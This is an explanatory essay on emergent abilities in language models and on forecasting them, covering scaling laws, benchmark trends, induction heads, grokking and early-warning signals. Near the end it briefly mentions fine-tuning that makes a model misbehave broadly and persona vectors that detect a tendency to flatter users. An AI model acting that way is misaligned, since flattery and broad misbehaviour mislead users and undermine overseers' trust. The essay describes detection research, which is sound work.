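In an experiment on English grammar, scores varied more among larger networks. The networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule is to move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the wrong one is to move whichever auxiliary comes first. From "My unicorn that can sing does move", the correct rule produces "Does my unicorn that can sing move?", while the wrong one produces "Can my unicorn that sing does move?" Networks with three layers scored around 70%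 because they followed neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but a few scored zero because they consistently followed the wrong rule.

### What changes at the jump

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when it acquires an ability. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of models with published copies from many points in training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

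One prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model has to continue with 9. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models solved this by the end of training, but some smaller models never did. Models of the same size solved it at very different times, and larger models solved it earlier on average. In the plotted run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then shot up between one saved copy of the model and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so an all-or-nothing score can't explain the jump.

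These jumps happen during training, whereas Wei's curves compare finished models of different sizes. The two are connected because a finished model has the ability only if the jump happened before training stopped. The jump tends to happen earlier in larger models, so more of them have the ability when training ends.

The change was mostly in the model's *attention heads*, components that determine how much information each token takes from each earlier token. Before the jump, two of the important heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, one head took information from the preceding token and the other from the token the model had to copy, and the model needed both heads.

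To test whether these patterns caused the jump, the team took the last copy saved before it and imposed the later attention patterns on up to 16 heads, without changing the parameters. This produced most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the earlier copies performed worse because they lacked these patterns. But the team picked the heads that helped most on the same prompt. They found similar jumps in three other simple tasks, but all of the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so nobody knows yet whether more advanced abilities appear in the same way.

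Baherwani and colleagues studied why a network might learn such a pattern suddenly, using an artificial task in which a network reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each new bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. This is the rule for the light with ten switches, except that the network also has to learn which input bits matter. As with the switches, using only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve the predictions. This probably explains why the loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply whenever the network learned to produce another output bit.

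When the team biased the attention heads towards the correct bits from the start, the network learned the task almost at once. The task was hardest when about half of the input bits mattered, which is also when there are the most possible combinations. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose 8.

A model can acquire abilities in jumps even if its overall loss falls smoothly. The loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, and each small jump affects only a few of them. If a model makes thousands of jumps at different times, the average will decline smoothly. Michaud and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2023, and the Pythia results fit it well.

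### When a jump is not emergence

Even a real jump might not be emergence as physicists and complexity scientists use the term. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". But the curves he re-scored compare whole models of different sizes, so their shape, smooth or jagged, doesn't show how any model's abilities depend on its parts.

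Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergence in physics from emergence in trained systems. In the first, which they call *knowledge-out* emergence, complexity comes out of simple parts. A quartz crystal, for instance, produces a voltage when you squeeze it. Nobody designed the silicon and oxygen atoms to do this, and it happens only when enough of them have bonded together.

In *knowledge-in* emergence, the system takes in structure from a complicated environment. Krakauer and colleagues give organisms, brains, economies and language models as examples. If a language model becomes good at arithmetic, the ability may have come from its training text, much as a program's abilities come from its programmer.

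That is why a jump in a score doesn't satisfy them. Suppose a program fails every test because it lacks its final loop. When the programmer adds the loop, the program passes every test. The score jumps only because the program is now complete.

Krakauer and colleagues want to find a simpler description that the network uses internally. One candidate comes from OthelloGPT, a small network that other researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, although nobody had shown it one. Krakauer and colleagues think even this case is uncertain, because a later study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network used it to choose moves was weak. The result also didn't depend on making the network larger, so it would not count as an emergent ability under Wei's definition.

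By this standard, the attention patterns in Pythia are more interesting than the jumps. The description "one head finds the preceding token and another finds the token to copy" is far shorter than a list of millions of parameters, and the team showed that these patterns affect the answer by imposing them on an earlier copy of the model. But the description covers only one very simple ability, and it is incomplete, since the model's performance improved further when the team changed more than two heads.

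## How well do trends and smaller models forecast what larger models can do?

Of all the things a developer might want to know about a model before training it, the loss is the easiest to forecast. It falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, so the developer can fit the curve to small models and extend it to a large one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this formula, which is an example of a *scaling law*:

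L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and b is a negative number. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict every word a person will write next. The other term is the loss that more compute can remove.

If a is 2, b is about −0.15 and c is 1.5, and compute is measured in multiples of the smallest training run, the removable part halves each time compute grows a hundredfold.

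| Compute | Removable loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

A developer who had trained only the first three models could forecast the fourth model's loss without knowing what any of the parameters do. The loss fell by 1 and then by 0.5, so it should fall by 0.25 next.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use a version with separate terms for the number of parameters, p, and the number of training tokens, d:

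L(p, d) = c + A/p^α + B/d^β

If you keep adding parameters but no text, the last term stays the same and the loss levels off above c.

Loss is easier to forecast than a particular ability partly because it averages over many predictions. A model with an even chance of answering each of 100 test questions correctly will typically score about 5 percentage points above or below 50% by luck. With a million independent questions, luck would typically move the score by only 0.05 points. Averaging also smooths out the small jumps a model makes as it learns.

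But few people want to know the loss for its own sake. A customer can't tell from a loss of 1.75 whether the model can write a working program. To know that, they need a forecast of *downstream* performance, meaning performance on particular tasks.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI very accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. It measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

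OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. This time the smaller models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how the smaller models did. It registered its forecasts before training finished. The report plots the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. According to the report, the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

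This is a good record, but OpenAI's formula predicts something narrower than GPT-4's coding ability. It predicts the average *logarithm* of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. If a model always solves one problem and solves another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 50.5%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 10%. Even a perfect forecast of the average logarithm would not reveal the average pass rate, which is closer to what a programmer cares about.

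The formula also requires problems that the smaller models can sometimes solve, because you can't take the logarithm of zero. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This means OpenAI was forecasting how fast an ability the smaller models already had would improve, which is easier than forecasting when a new one will appear. Outsiders can't repeat the forecast because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute.

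OpenAI gives a task called Hindsight Neglect as its example of an ability that remained hard to predict. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50 is a bad one, even if the gambler wins. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the prompt first gives several solved examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, then asks about a case in which a good bet lost or a bad bet won. The examples are correct but misleading, because they also fit the rule "a bet was good if it won".

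The task came from a contest for problems on which larger models do worse. Among OpenAI's smaller models, scores fell as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extending the trend would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4. A plausible explanation is that a slightly better model picks up the misleading rule more readily, while a much better one works out the odds. The smaller models' scores gave no indication of when the second effect would outweigh the first.

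### From loss to a multiple-choice score

Even without such a reversal, converting the loss into a score can discard a lot of information that a forecaster could use. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this through each step of the calculation for multiple-choice tests, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

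A model first gives each answer option a probability as a continuation of the text, out of all possible continuations. The tester then ignores the other continuations and rescales the options' probabilities to add up to 1. The tester marks the model right if the correct option has the highest probability.

A larger model can do worse on a multiple-choice test even when it gives the right option a higher probability. Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives the right one a probability of 1% and the wrong one 0.5%. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives the right option 67%, so the model passes. A larger model gives them 2% and 3%. The right option's probability has doubled, but it is only 40% after rescaling, so the larger model fails.

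Schaeffer and colleagues also give an example with four options, where the correct one has a probability of 0.4. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model is right. If one wrong option gets 0.5, the model is wrong. The average probability of a wrong option is 0.2 in both cases, so forecasting that average wouldn't help predict whether the model is right.

For each question, they measured how closely the result of each step tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a test of school science, the correlation between compute and the logarithm of the right answer's probability was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After they rescaled the probabilities, the correlation was that high for only about 40%, and marking answers right or wrong weakened it further. Using the Brier score, which had smoothed out some jumps in Schaeffer's earlier work, did not restore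 the correlation, because that score also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options.

This explains why single questions are hard to forecast, but it is weaker evidence about whole tests, because the correlations are for one question at a time. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts between wrong options don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability to a wrong option matters only if that option can overtake the right one. They are correct, but the share of questions on which a wrong option overtakes the right one could still change smoothly with compute. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

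### Forecasting an ability before it appears

A forecaster has much less information when every existing model scores no better than chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got more information from such models by *fine-tuning* them, or training them further on the task itself. The models then began to beat chance at a higher loss than they otherwise would have. The more examples the researchers used, the higher that loss was.

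They describe the score with a line that is flat and then rises:

Score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing, L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, E is the loss at which the score starts to improve, and A is the number of points the score gains for each unit that L falls below E. If B is 25%, E is 2.2 and A is 100, a model with a loss of 2.3 scores 25% and one with a loss of 2.0 scores 45%.

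To forecast E for a model without fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted the curve

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that a tester would normally put in the prompt.

The researchers tested this method on four benchmarks, using copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, and checked the results against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts of the threshold were within 0.1 nats of the true value. A nat is a unit of loss equal to about 1.44 bits. They then withheld the better copies to see how early the method worked. It could forecast the threshold across a 4.3-fold increase in compute on MMLU and 3.9-fold on GSM8K, but only 2.3-fold on a grammar test and 1.9-fold on a common-sense test.

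They had also compared several formulas on these same four benchmarks, where they already knew the answers, so the results are less impressive than four blind forecasts would be. An error of 0.1 nats can also correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate experiment, they forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a hard set of coding problems once their loss fell 0.15 nats below that of the largest one. By their conversion, that would take an increase from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no model of that size to test the forecast on.

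Snell and colleagues contrast their factor of about four in compute with the factor of 1,000 for GPT-4's coding score. The comparison shows how much harder it is to forecast an ability that small models lack. A developer planning to use ten times as much compute for the next model could not rely on their method to predict its new abilities.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) takes a related approach, giving models hints instead of extra training. It fits a single curve relating performance to compute and the amount of help, then uses the curve to forecast how well the largest models in a family will do without hints. These forecasts beat a baseline in some comparisons.

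### Forecasting one score from others

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compares the standard benchmark scores of 77 published models from 21 families, without training any new ones. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so three numbers per model account for about 97% of the variation between models. One of these numbers, roughly an overall average, accounts for nearly 80%.

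Within each family, this overall number rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but families differed in how much compute they needed to reach a given level. Ruan and colleagues then used an S-shaped curve called a *sigmoid* to relate the three numbers to the score on another task. The formula is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is a weighted sum of the three numbers.

| x | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
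| Score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Equal steps in x produce small gains at first, then large ones, then small ones again. Someone who sees only the scores 2% and 12% might expect slow progress, but if she knows the curve is a sigmoid, she can forecast the rise to 50% and 88%.

To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and forecast the scores of 30 stronger ones. They included four tasks that Wei had labelled as emergent, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. With so many models, the apparent jumps were steep but smooth curves, and the forecasts were accurate. Forecasts from compute alone were much worse. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The formulas still worked, which is better evidence than a good fit to models that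 already existed.

But you need a model's standard scores to forecast another score this way. The method is therefore most useful once a model exists, for example to estimate how well the model will act as an agent without running an expensive test. For a planned model, you would first have to forecast the standard scores from earlier models in its family, and a new training method could change how efficiently the family uses compute.

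Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the main number is largely a stand-in for model size. He proposes a statistical model that separates size from ability and allows for errors in the benchmarks, and finds that it predicts scores on unfamiliar tests better. His objection matters less for forecasting than for calling the number "general ability". The number must also contain more than size, since it forecast the stronger models' performance better than size did.

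### How often the curves fit

These studies tested forecasts on selected tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often a simple curve fits at all. They plotted scores on 46 tasks from an earlier experiment against the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) showed the smooth improvement researchers usually assume. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to reveal a clear curve, or had no visible trend.

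The trend also depended on which text researchers used to measure loss, a detail that a forecaster might overlook. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure their loss on some common text. When they used ordinary web pages, two training collections looked equally good for a test about everyday situations, but one looked much better when they used computer code. On a reading test, the same change reversed which collection looked better.

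Another team had tested some of the same tasks with slightly different models and question formats. On a common-sense test, one team's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the second team's results showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

That last case is a reason not to treat 39% as the limit on how many abilities can be predicted. Some tasks showed no trend because of how the researchers tested them, and some jumps followed a sigmoid, a regular curve that is hard to extend from its flat part. The figure does show that forecasters shouldn't assume without checking that a new task will follow a smooth curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple law in controlled experiments, but that models with similar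 compute can differ widely after further training.

More flexible methods can forecast more accurately than a standard S-shaped curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the curve. The method also worked on model families that were not in the network's training data. However, it needs scores from earlier in a model's training, so it is better suited to forecasting the rest of a run than a run that hasn't started.

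Most of this evidence comes from fairly easy tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that nobody had tested the earlier methods on harder reasoning tasks, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. These harder tasks are closer to what developers now want to forecast.

### How small can the models be?

Forecasts from small models are useful only if the small models take much less compute to train than the large ones. If you increase parameters and text together, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. They also found that poor tuning was the main cause of the erratic results that had led many researchers to conclude that models this small can't reveal a scaling law.

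Before training, a developer chooses *hyperparameters*, settings such as how much to adjust the parameters at each step. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations. For models with 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. Trying four combinations at each size therefore gives about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. The smaller model will often look worse than it should, which distorts the curve.

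Testing only 4 or 16 combinations per size did not yield a usable law. Testing 64 gave a clear but imprecise law, and 256 gave an accurate one. The law fitted to models with 4 to 34 million parameters correctly forecast the loss of a model with 268 million, which was about eight times the size of the largest fitted model and used roughly sixty times the compute.

Extending the curve much further is risky because small errors grow. In the table at the start, suppose you measured the second loss as 2.52 instead of 2.50. Your forecast for the fourth model would be 1.72 instead of 1.75, which is tolerable. But your estimate of c, the loss that no amount of compute can remove, would be 1.41 instead of 1.5, an error more than four times as large as the measurement error. The further you extend the curve, the more your forecast depends on c.

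Lourie's team ran into this problem when they compared two designs that differ in where the network rescales its internal values. The design that did worse at every size they tested appeared to do better eventually if each design had its own c, but not if both had the same c. The team sensibly relied on the results at the sizes they had tested.

They also rely on Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss have roughly equal abilities, which holds only if the training data stay the same. A developer can therefore use small models to choose a better design, but if she also changes the training data, a lower loss no longer guarantees a more capable model. This is a serious restriction because new models usually come with new data.

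### Aggregate trends and single benchmarks

You can also forecast a new model's score by extending the trend in past releases, without training small models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch used data up to December 2025 to estimate that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Thirteen months of growth at that rate gives about 166 for September 2026, and Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists 167 for the model OpenAI released that month. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch later estimated the rate at 14 points a year.

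This forecast works partly because it starts after progress sped up. Before April 2024, progress was about half as fast. Extending that older rate from GPT-4's score in March 2023 would have given a forecast of about 153 for September 2026. An index that has risen steadily for years can still speed up without warning.

Progress on single benchmarks has been far less steady. When Epoch released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of 0.5% in its spring paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), then 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

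The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and people with a strong forecasting record. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores are less erratic than they look, though. Fitting a sigmoid to the March and July scores and extending it to early September gives a forecast of about 60% to 66%, depending on the exact date of the first score. This is only one case, and it is easy to find a curve that fits once you know the result. Nobody could have drawn the curve in March, when there was only a single score near zero. Snell's team faced the same difficulty, and by the time scores have risen enough to fit a curve, the test may be nearly solved.

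### What a score measures

A forecaster can also predict a test score correctly but be wrong about the ability the test is meant to measure. Kearns reviews several ways this can happen. Models may have seen the questions during training, the answer key may be wrong, and companies may publish only their best results. In some tests, changing the names in an arithmetic problem changes the score substantially, although the arithmetic is the same.

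According to the GPT-4 report, OpenAI found that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally got into the training data, so it left that benchmark out of its results. OpenAI also deliberately trained the model on some of the practice problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and its predecessor scored 57%, but readers can't tell from those scores how much of the gain came from the practice problems.

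Errors in a test can also limit scores. Epoch's correction of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems. Even a perfect model loses marks when the answer key is wrong, so a forecast of near-perfect scores on the original test might have failed even if the models became as capable as predicted.

Even the software around a model can change its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up that the ARC Prize Foundation uses for every company's models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a set-up that included OpenAI's tools for managing what stays in the model's context. A forecast of a model's ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the set-up.

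Kearns argues that combining many benchmarks gives a better estimate of an ability than using any one of them. Averaging reduces errors that differ from test to test. But if the questions from most tests leak into the training data, those tests' scores rise together, and averaging doesn't remove the error.

### Should averages be easier to forecast?

The average score across many benchmarks can rise steadily even if each ability appears suddenly. Suppose 50 benchmarks each jump from 0% to 100% at a random moment within the next five years. Each has a one-in-five chance of jumping next year, so you can't say which ones will. But you would expect about ten to jump, so the average should rise by about 20 points, give or take 6.

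That calculation assumes the jumps are independent. Averaging removes only the surprises particular to one benchmark. A new training method could bring many jumps forward at once, and then the average would rise faster too.

Shalizi and Moore's test for a coarse-grained summary is whether further details would improve the forecast. A summary isn't necessarily predictable just because it is an average. Loss nearly passes the test when developers keep the same data and training method, because they can forecast it from compute without examining any parameters. Loss fails the test when the data change, because models with the same loss may then have different abilities.

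Averaging a model's loss also seems to discard information that is useful for forecasting particular tasks. The network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* made better forecasts from losses on individual tokens than from their average. Two models can have the same average loss because one is better at predicting code and the other at predicting dialogue, so forecasting which will write better programs requires keeping those losses separate.

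## Can a network's internal parts show what it will be able to do?

Scaling laws and benchmark trends are based on a model's size, compute or scores, not on its internal parts. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to identify those parts, work out what each one computes, and use that to explain the network's behaviour. If anyone can predict a model's abilities from its components, this is the most direct way to do it.

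Researchers usually study parts such as attention heads and *features* rather than single parameters. A feature is a pattern of activity in the network that corresponds to something recognisable, such as text being in French. A *circuit* is a set of parts that together carry out a particular computation.

### A circuit that copies

The pair of heads that appeared suddenly in the Pythia models forms the field's best-known circuit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied it in 34 models at Anthropic. Suppose a model has to continue the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two heads in different layers do the work:

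1. The *previous-token head* copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "sat" then also holds the information that "cat" came just before.
2. The *induction head* starts from the last "cat" and looks for an earlier position that holds the information "cat came just before". It finds "sat" and makes "sat" more probable as the next token.

The rule is the same for any tokens, so it works even on random sequences that weren't in the model's training data. The second head depends on the first head's output, so a one-layer network shouldn't be able to form the circuit, and the team found induction heads in two-layer networks but not in one-layer ones.

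They also changed the design of some networks so that each position automatically received information about the token before it. One-layer networks then learned to make much better use of earlier text, which they never did otherwise, and deeper networks learned to do so sooner. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that this is better evidence than switching off a head in a finished model, which shows only that the model needs that head. Changing when the circuit can form tests whether the circuit makes the ability appear.

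In ordinary training, induction heads formed within a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at *in-context learning*, which means using earlier text to predict later text without changing the parameters. Olsson and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The overall loss curve had only a small bump.

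*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of every size. The evidence was strong in small models, but in large ones it was mainly that the heads and the ability appeared together. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested larger models by switching off all their induction heads. On made-up token sequences, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion did far worse than before but still beat chance, so something else in it must have helped. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

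*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theory of when the circuit should appear. The training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length should make it take about four times as long. Many laws of this kind would be useful for forecasting, but this one comes from a very simple task and a simplified network.

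### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 60 plus 70 is 17, just as 9 plus 5 is 2 on an ordinary clock. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

The network quickly got every training sum right but still did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, or *epochs*, its accuracy on the unseen sums shot up to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

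The team then worked out how the finished network did the sums. It turns each number n into an angle, which is kn/113 of a full turn for some whole number k. It combines the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b, using the rules for sines and cosines that students learn in trigonometry. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score that depends on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is lower for every other answer.

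One value of k isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. If k is 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network used five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.99. If all five scores counted equally, that wrong answer would get a total of about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

To check this explanation, the team removed parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies increased the loss substantially, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

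They then took two measurements on copies of the network saved earlier in training. The *restricted loss* is the network's loss when it can use only the five frequencies. The *excluded loss* is its loss on the training sums when it can use everything except those frequencies. Both changed long before the test accuracy did.

| Epochs | Accuracy on unseen sums | What happens inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Low | The network memorises the training sums |
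| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still low | The rotation circuit grows and gradually takes over |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Jumps to nearly 100% | The memorised answers disappear |

The last stage happens because the training procedure constantly pushes the parameters towards zero. The rotation circuit can solve the task with smaller parameters than memorisation needs, so the network keeps the circuit and loses the memorised answers.

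Someone watching these two measurements could have seen the ability developing thousands of epochs before it showed in the test results. But the team knew which five frequencies to watch only because they had already analyzed the finished network. They also say they could not predict when the jump would come. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings still has the weakness that researchers find the mechanism at the end of training and then trace it backwards.

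The mechanism led to at least one prediction. In 2023, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They therefore predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general solution goes back to memorising, and their experiments confirmed it. Nobody has shown that the numbers from such experiments apply to large language models, which train on far more text, and on most of it only a few times.

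### Forecasts made in advance

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether the previous-token head could serve as an early warning of the induction head. The induction head can't work without the previous-token head, which should therefore form first.

Howe trained 30 two-layer networks, identical except for their random seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. All 30 learned to copy repeated text, the earliest at step 5,650 and the latest at step 7,400.

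Networks that formed the previous-token head early also learned to copy early. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, where 1 would mean the networks formed the head and learned to copy in exactly the same order. The head passed Howe's threshold a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, which is about 15% of the training up to that point.

A rule based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it was detecting a jump that had already begun. Reporting only the correlation would have made the two rules look equally good.

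Howe then published a fixed rule that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on new networks. The rule was right for all ten networks in a wider design with less repetition in the text, and for nine out of ten with a new artificial language.

A warning sign also has to be absent when the ability isn't coming. Howe therefore trained 15 networks that couldn't learn induction, ten because their text contained no repetition and five because they had only one layer. The warning sign didn't appear in any of them.

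Howe then designed a language to make the rule fail. In it, knowing the previous token helps predict the next one even when nothing repeats, so training favors a previous-token head whether or not the network can learn induction. As Howe had predicted, the head formed in all ten networks where induction was impossible, falsely signaling induction each time.

Requiring two signs at once, the head and the first slight improvement in copying, solved this problem. The combination gave no false alarms in either language. It ranked all ten networks that could learn induction in the right order and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Slight copying was also unreliable by itself, giving brief false alarms in two of those ten networks. The two signs work better together, but this isn't pure synergy like the staircase switches, because the head alone was informative in the first language.

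The gap of about 975 steps depended on the training settings. It more than doubled when Howe halved either the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, or the amount of text in each step. But across 80 networks, the alarm came after about 84% of the training steps needed for the ability to appear. Howe therefore switched to a rule that predicts when the ability will appear by multiplying the step of the alarm by 1.11 to 1.36. If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the ability should appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The ability appeared within the predicted range in all five new networks trained at a learning rate Howe hadn't used before.

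The new rule is more general but much less precise. In this example it gives a range 1,250 steps wide, while the original 30 networks all learned to copy within 1,750 steps of one another. Guessing the midpoint of that 1,750-step span every time would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. The earlier rule was much more accurate, with a range of only 150 steps either side, but it works only for settings that keep the pace of learning the same.

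Howe is the sole author, ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card, and registered the predictions in a personal public repository rather than with an outside body. The forecasts cover one ability in very small networks. In three families of larger published models, the previous-token head appeared before the copying ability, which is consistent with the forecasts. After training on a billion tokens, OLMo-2 had the head but could not yet copy. But all five sets of Pythia models that Howe examined acquired the ability at the same published checkpoint, so they can't show whether the head predicts differences between individual runs.

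The most serious limit is that the successful forecasts relied on already knowing how induction works. Researchers had found the circuit by studying models that already had the ability, and a developer worried about an ability that no model has yet acquired has no such model to study. In earlier experiments on grokking, Howe had also tried a general signal that required no knowledge of the mechanism. It seemed at first to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it gave false alarms on new networks and turned out to be responding largely to changes Howe had made to the training.

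### Forecasting the effects of further training

Researchers have made more progress in forecasting how further training will change an existing large model. Barez and colleagues describe two examples from 2026. In one, internal features helped predict whether fine-tuning would make a model misbehave broadly, sometimes before tests of its behaviour revealed the problem. In the other, activity inside a model before fine-tuning predicted how well it would score on alignment tests afterwards.

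A method from 2025 uses *persona vectors*, which are directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to traits, such as a tendency to flatter the user. Before fine-tuning begins, developers can measure how far each training example points in one of these directions and flag examples that would probably strengthen the trait. They need to know which trait to look for.

These methods do not explain the whole model, but they can need much less computing than methods that trace circuits in detail. One circuit-tracing tool can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips for a model with 9 billion parameters, and the largest models are many times bigger.

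### Too complex to take apart?

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is a mistaken approach. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists do not explain a decision by adding up what every neuron does. A large AI model is also a complex system, with a huge number of parts that each have a small effect. Some models keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that how the parts are organised matters far more than what any part does alone.

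They also argue that a good explanation would have to be impossibly short. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes, while a person can keep about a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If it captured everything the model did, developers could presumably build a far smaller model that worked just as well. An explanation that left out the unusual cases would miss the ones that matter most for safety.

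The argument about length is convincing for an explanation of everything a model does. Nanda's network illustrates it, because once you know that it adds numbers on a clock, you can replace it with one line of code. But a forecaster usually wants to know about one ability, and a short explanation can be enough for that, as the gas law is for pressure. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a circuit that explains 99% of a model's answers may be no help in predicting the other 1%.

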